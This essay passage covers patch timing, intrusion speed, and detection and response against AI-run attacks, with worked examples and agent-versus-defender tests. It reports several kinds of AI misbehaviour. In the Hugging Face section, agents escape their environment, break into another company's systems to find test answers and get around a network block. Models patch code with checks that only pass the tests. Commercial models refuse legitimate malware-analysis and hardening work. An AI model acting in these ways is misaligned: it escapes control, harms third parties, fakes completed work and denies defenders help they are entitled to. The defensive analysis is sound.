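A bad fix can also create a new flaw. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted on a security mailing list, May (2026) warns against simple patches that look good, citing a 2006 change to Debian Linux's version of the encryption software OpenSSL. The change made the software's secret keys guessable, and nobody discovered the problem until 2008. A hurried fix can be incomplete too, as with PaperCut's first two emergency patches, which left customers only partly protected.

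AI doesn't yet solve this problem. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious, complex flaws. A patch counted as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change the program's behaviour. Both models had low success rates. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause. Results from six difficult flaws are weak evidence about routine ones, but defenders would be most tempted to use a quick automatic patch when a flaw is difficult.

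Whether to delay a patch for testing depends on the chance of a break-in during the delay. Suppose a patch has a one in 200 chance of causing a fault that would lose a company one day's output, and a week of testing would catch that fault. A break-in would lose the company 30 days' output. Waiting the full week makes sense only if the chance of a break-in is below about one in 42,000 per day. An internet-facing server that attackers are already looking for is unlikely to meet that condition, but an office computer might if an attacker would need to have an account on it already to use the flaw.

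Some equipment can't be patched on a faster schedule. Xiao and colleagues give the examples of industrial control systems and medical devices, which often have fixed maintenance windows or guaranteed running times. If a machine can restart only once every 90 days, a patch released at a random moment waits an average of 45 days to be installed. An exploit that appears 30 days after the patch leaves such machines exposed for 20 days on average, compared with almost 45 days for one that appears after six hours. Releasing patches faster would barely shorten this exposure, so owners would have to isolate the machines from likely attackers or schedule maintenance more often.

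## How faster intrusions affect detection and response

Defenders have to notice an intruder in their network, work out what is happening and cut off access before the intruder does serious damage. Many are already too slow to stop human attackers. Criminals take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine, while the median intrusion goes unnoticed for 14 days. Faster agents therefore matter most to organisations that can already respond within an hour or two, and they may have to isolate suspicious machines automatically to keep up.

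### Two sums of times

Suppose that an attacker needs n steps to get from first access to a damaging goal, and that these steps take a₁, a₂ and so on. The defenders stop the attack if

detection time + investigation time + containment time < a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

Detection time ends when a person or an automated system raises an alarm, investigation time ends when the defenders decide that the alarm is real, and containment time ends when the attacker can no longer continue. Both sides of the inequality start at first access, so a company that measures its response time from the alarm leaves out detection, which is often the longest part.

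In a hypothetical attack, an agent takes over an office computer at a law firm. It takes 4 minutes to find a saved password, 6 to log in to the file server, 5 to find the client records and 7 to copy them out. These steps take 22 minutes in total. A security program raises an alarm after 5 minutes.

| Response | Detection | Investigation | Containment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst reviews the alarm | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 minutes | 37 minutes |
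| A rule isolates the computer automatically | 5 minutes | None | 1 minute | 6 minutes |

The analyst cuts off the computer 15 minutes after the agent has taken the records, while the automatic rule cuts it off before the agent reaches the file server. Both responses would have stopped a person who needed three hours for the same steps. But automatic isolation can't make up for slow detection. If the alarm had come after 25 minutes, the firm would have lost the records with either response.

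Agents can also make containment take longer. In the ransomware case that took under ten hours, Unit 42 found that the attacker had used agents to set up several routes back in, through login keys, cloud accounts and the system that builds the company's software. Isolating one machine would have left the other routes open. Unit 42 therefore recommends automatic responses that revoke passwords, end login sessions and isolate cloud accounts at once.

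### How fast intruders move

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the average breakout time for criminal groups was 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest was 27 seconds. It reports that the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which means it fell by 40%, from about 48 minutes.

CrowdStrike's average covers criminal intrusions in general, including those by people at keyboards and by ordinary scripts, so it doesn't measure the speed of AI agents. The company gives no separate average for attackers who used AI. CyberScoop reports that 82% of the attacks CrowdStrike detected in 2025 involved no malware, and links this to hands-on work and the abuse of legitimate tools and passwords. Even the 27-second case doesn't require AI, since a script with a working password could log in to a second machine in that time.

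Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) argues that these figures make the industry's "1-10-60" rule obsolete. The rule allows one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and 60 to remediate it. That total of 71 minutes is too slow if isolating the machine takes the full hour. But defenders who kept to the first two limits would finish investigating after 11 minutes. They would then have 18 minutes to isolate the machine before an average breakout, and could complete the rest of the remediation afterwards.

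Some attackers do damage without any breakout. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group, Snarky Spider, that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The data was in online business applications, so the group didn't need to reach a second machine.

Time to data theft is a useful second measure. Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026*, based on more than 750 incidents in 2025, gives a median of two days from first compromise to theft. In the fastest quarter of incidents, attackers stole data within 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes the year before.

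This fourfold drop overstates the change, since the share of thefts within an hour rose only from 19% to 22%. The 25th percentile in 2024 fell between one and five hours, a range with few cases, so a shift of a few percentage points moved it a long way. On these figures, a defender who contained every intruder within an hour would have prevented 81% of the thefts in 2024 and 78% in 2025.

Better organisation among criminals can save as much time as AI does. Some groups specialise in getting into networks and pass the access to other groups, who carry out the main attack. Google Cloud reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A minor malware alert can therefore now mean that a ransomware group already has access.

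### A ransomware attack in 25 minutes

The best-known figure for a fast AI intrusion comes from a simulation. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (2025) reports that the company's researchers simulated a ransomware attack with AI at every stage and got from the initial compromise to data theft in 25 minutes. That time doesn't include encrypting the victim's files.

Palo Alto Networks calls this a 100-fold increase in speed. It seems to be comparing the simulation with the two days that real attackers typically took in 2024, which is about 115 times as long. But real attackers faced defences, may have taken breaks and didn't always need to hurry. In one in five of the 2024 cases, the theft took less than an hour, so the simulation was less than two and a half times as fast as those thefts. The company doesn't describe the target network, the number of attempts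 or any defenders. It also sells products for stopping such attacks.

A later Unit 42 test was faster. daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack* reports that, after a single instruction, a team of three specialised agents went from first access to data theft in a Google Cloud environment in two to three minutes. The law firm's six-minute automatic rule would have been too late to stop an attack that fast.

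### How long detection takes

Dwell time is the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices. Google Cloud puts the median for 2025 at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%. The median was 9 days in those cases and 25 when an outsider told them, according to longform.social.

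Mandiant attributes the increase largely to espionage and the North Korean workers, who try to stay hidden for as long as possible, so it doesn't show that defenders became slower. The sample is also skewed because it consists of incidents that Mandiant investigated, and an intrusion that an automatic rule stops after six minutes is unlikely to need outside investigators.

A company that takes 14 days to notice an intruder is already too slow to stop a typical data theft, which takes two days. It would also lose the data if an agent did the same theft in 25 minutes. Faster attacks would matter more to a company that can contain an intruder within an hour. It could have prevented about four-fifths of recent thefts, but it would prevent none if every attacker needed only 25 minutes.

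### Tests with live defenders

Most timed tests of agents, including AISI's cyber ranges, have no active defenders, so they measure only how long the attacker takes. A few experiments in 2026 also put an AI defender on the network.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), one copy of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a network that another copy defended. The defender had a 30-minute head start, which it used to remove malware and strengthen the network. It detected the attack at 32 minutes and contained it at 48, and the attacker didn't compromise any machines. If those times include the head start, the defender detected the attack two minutes after it began and contained it 18 minutes after it began.

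The researchers also tried another model, alias2-mini, as the defender. It never detected and contained the actual attack, but it had put rules in place that blocked movement between machines. The researchers ended the exercise after 4 hours and 39 minutes because it was repeating itself without progress. By then, the attacker had compromised nothing. The defender won despite being slower in this test, because those rules had made the attack take longer than the attacker could manage.

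*BlueSTAR* (2026) tested an AI defender on seven attack sequences, six of them on a mock power company's network. The attacking agent retried failed steps, switched methods when blocked and recreated accounts after the defender removed them. When the signs of attack were clear, the defender fully contained the attack, and the gap before the attacker's next step was long enough that small variations in timing made no difference.

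But this attacker could not observe the defender's decisions and change its strategy in response. It couldn't tell a deliberate network block from a lost connection. A real attacker's agent may do better, so the result probably overstates how well the defender would do in practice.

These experiments also measure different things. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), which set an AI defender against agents imitating five known hacking groups, measures detection time from the attacker's first observable action. An agent that worked unseen for an hour before setting off an alarm could therefore have a detection time of seconds. The study counts an attack as successful if the agent gains network-wide control or spreads to at least three machines, whereas the main result in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* is the number of machines lost.

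*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of the field, finds no common measure of how fast attackers and defenders work. It concludes that the available accounts show a need for faster defence but don't establish a measured advantage for either side.

### Four and a half days at Hugging Face

The strongest real-world evidence for the claim that agents act faster than human defenders is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for the answers to a test. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates the first action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions,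 an average of one every 22 seconds.

The agents spent part of that time on other companies' systems. They were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to an extract from the company's timeline that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that they went from a foothold in one small part of the system to administrator control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

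Thirteen hours is long compared with the 25-minute simulation and should have given people enough time to step in. Several security tools had picked up signs of the attack. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that Hugging Face's AI system connected these signs but failed to alert the team on call. Much of the attack also took place over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a serious alarm now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

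The agents got as far as they did at Hugging Face because nobody alerted the staff promptly, not because they moved faster than the staff could respond. A human attacker could have benefited from the same failure. If the alarm had gone out promptly, the staff could probably have prevented most of the intrusion, even if they had taken an hour to review the alert.

### Does speed make agents easier to catch?

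A fast agent leaves more traces than a careful person. According to Unit 42, signs of an AI-run attack include bursts of requests, many simultaneous logins and notes that agents leave for one another. Elastic, which sells detection software, says its existing rules already cover the kinds of behaviour seen at Hugging Face.

But noise can also hide an attack. According to dyb, in *Attacker Work Effort Finally Has a Unit*, Hugging Face found that thousands of failed actions had hidden the path that worked. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that each early probe was too minor to trigger a response. More noise therefore helps defenders only if their system adds up weak signals and alerts someone.

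Decoys are a more reliable way to use an agent's speed against it. SANS recommends planting fake passwords, accounts and machines, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. Honest users have no reason to touch a decoy, so an alarm from one very likely means a real intrusion. The agent also wastes time on the decoy, which gives defenders more time to respond.

An attacker could tell the agent to work slowly and quietly, which would make the attack harder to spot but give up the speed advantage.

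### Barriers that work at any speed

Some defences don't depend on responding faster than the attacker. At Hugging Face, one stolen password-like credential gave the agents an administrator's control of several groups of machines because someone had given it far too many rights, as noze explains. With the correct rights, the credential would not have given the agents that control, however fast they worked.

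In the ransomware case, the attacker tried to plant hidden access in the files that set up the company's cloud systems. Rules against unapproved changes to those files stopped the attempt. If a change needs another person's approval, the attacker has to wait for that person, no matter how fast the model is.

Segmentation, which divides a network into sections and restricts traffic between them, works similarly. It may be one reason the AI-run PaperCut attack took over so few whole networks, although the attacker also left many victims alone. Unit 42 found that preventable gaps, such as excessive access rights and patchy security coverage, contributed to more than 90% of the breaches it investigated. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends familiar measures, including minimal access rights and short-lived credentials.

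An agent may still get around a single barrier. When Hugging Face's systems blocked direct outgoing traffic, the agents routed it through a public service on the company's platform.

### Investigating with AI

Defenders can also use agents to respond faster. Hugging Face used them to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, rebuild the timeline and list the credentials that the attackers had touched. It says this took hours instead of the usual days.

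The AI-assisted analysis also made the clean-up more complete. The attacking agents had disguised their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. The analysis helped decode the rest. If the company had replaced only the secrets that search found, the attackers could have used the others to get back in.

The company itself estimated the reduction from days to hours, and Siddik points out that there is no comparable measurement of people doing the same work. The analysis also covered the full log of the attack, so most of the analysis probably took place after the attackers had lost access. It sped up the recovery, but it doesn't show that AI could have stopped the intrusion sooner.

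Hugging Face lost some time because the commercial models it tried first refused to help. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator studying attack code from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Siddik cites a test in which models refused 34.3% of malware-analysis tasks and 43.8% of tasks that involved strengthening a system. A team that discovers this problem during an attack will take longer to investigate, so Hugging Face advises others to choose and test a model beforehand.

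AI could also help defenders during an attack. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring agents that respond to an alarm by fetching logs and checking related accounts and machines. At the law firm, an agent that reviewed the alarm in five minutes instead of 30 would have let the firm contain the attack after 12 minutes. The attacker would not yet have copied the records but would already have reached the file server, so the firm would have had to isolate both machines.

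### When the alarm is false

Automatic containment removes the human check that might catch a false alarm. False alarms are a serious problem because real intrusions are rare among suspicious events. CrowdStrike says its systems produce more than 14 million leads a day for its threat hunters, who send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads. One intrusion can produce many leads, and a lead is much weaker evidence than a finished alarm, but a rule that isolated a machine for every lead would almost always be wrong.

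Harmless AI agents may make fast intrusions harder to detect. CrowdStrike reports that AI agents now trigger leads at 2.5 times the rate of humans. A developer's coding agent can trigger leads because, like an intruder, it runs commands quickly and opens many files, so the figure doesn't mean that agents carry out 2.5 times as many attacks. A rule designed to catch fast intruders could easily cut off that developer.

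Whether to isolate a machine before anyone reviews the alarm depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, D the extra damage if the defenders wait for a review, and C the cost of isolating a machine by mistake. Immediate isolation is worthwhile if

p > C / (C + D)

Suppose waiting would cost a company $500,000 in a real attack. If wrongly isolating an office laptop would cost $500, the company should isolate it when the chance of a real attack is above 0.1%. If wrongly isolating the server that handles all its orders would cost $100,000, the threshold rises to about 17%. An alarm with a 5% chance of being real would therefore justify isolating the laptop but not the server.

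An attacker who knows about such a rule could set off alarms on purpose so that the company shuts down its own systems. The company could limit this by keeping a person in charge of its most important servers, but it would then respond more slowly to attacks on them.

Automatic repair is riskier than isolation. In *Rising From the Ashes*, Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) argue that agents could act quickly enough to fix a program during an attack. They warn that a bad repair can be worse than a crash, for example if the program keeps running but lets the attacker bypass an access check. A bad repair may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it, whereas wrongly isolating a laptop causes an obvious problem that someone can undo in minutes.
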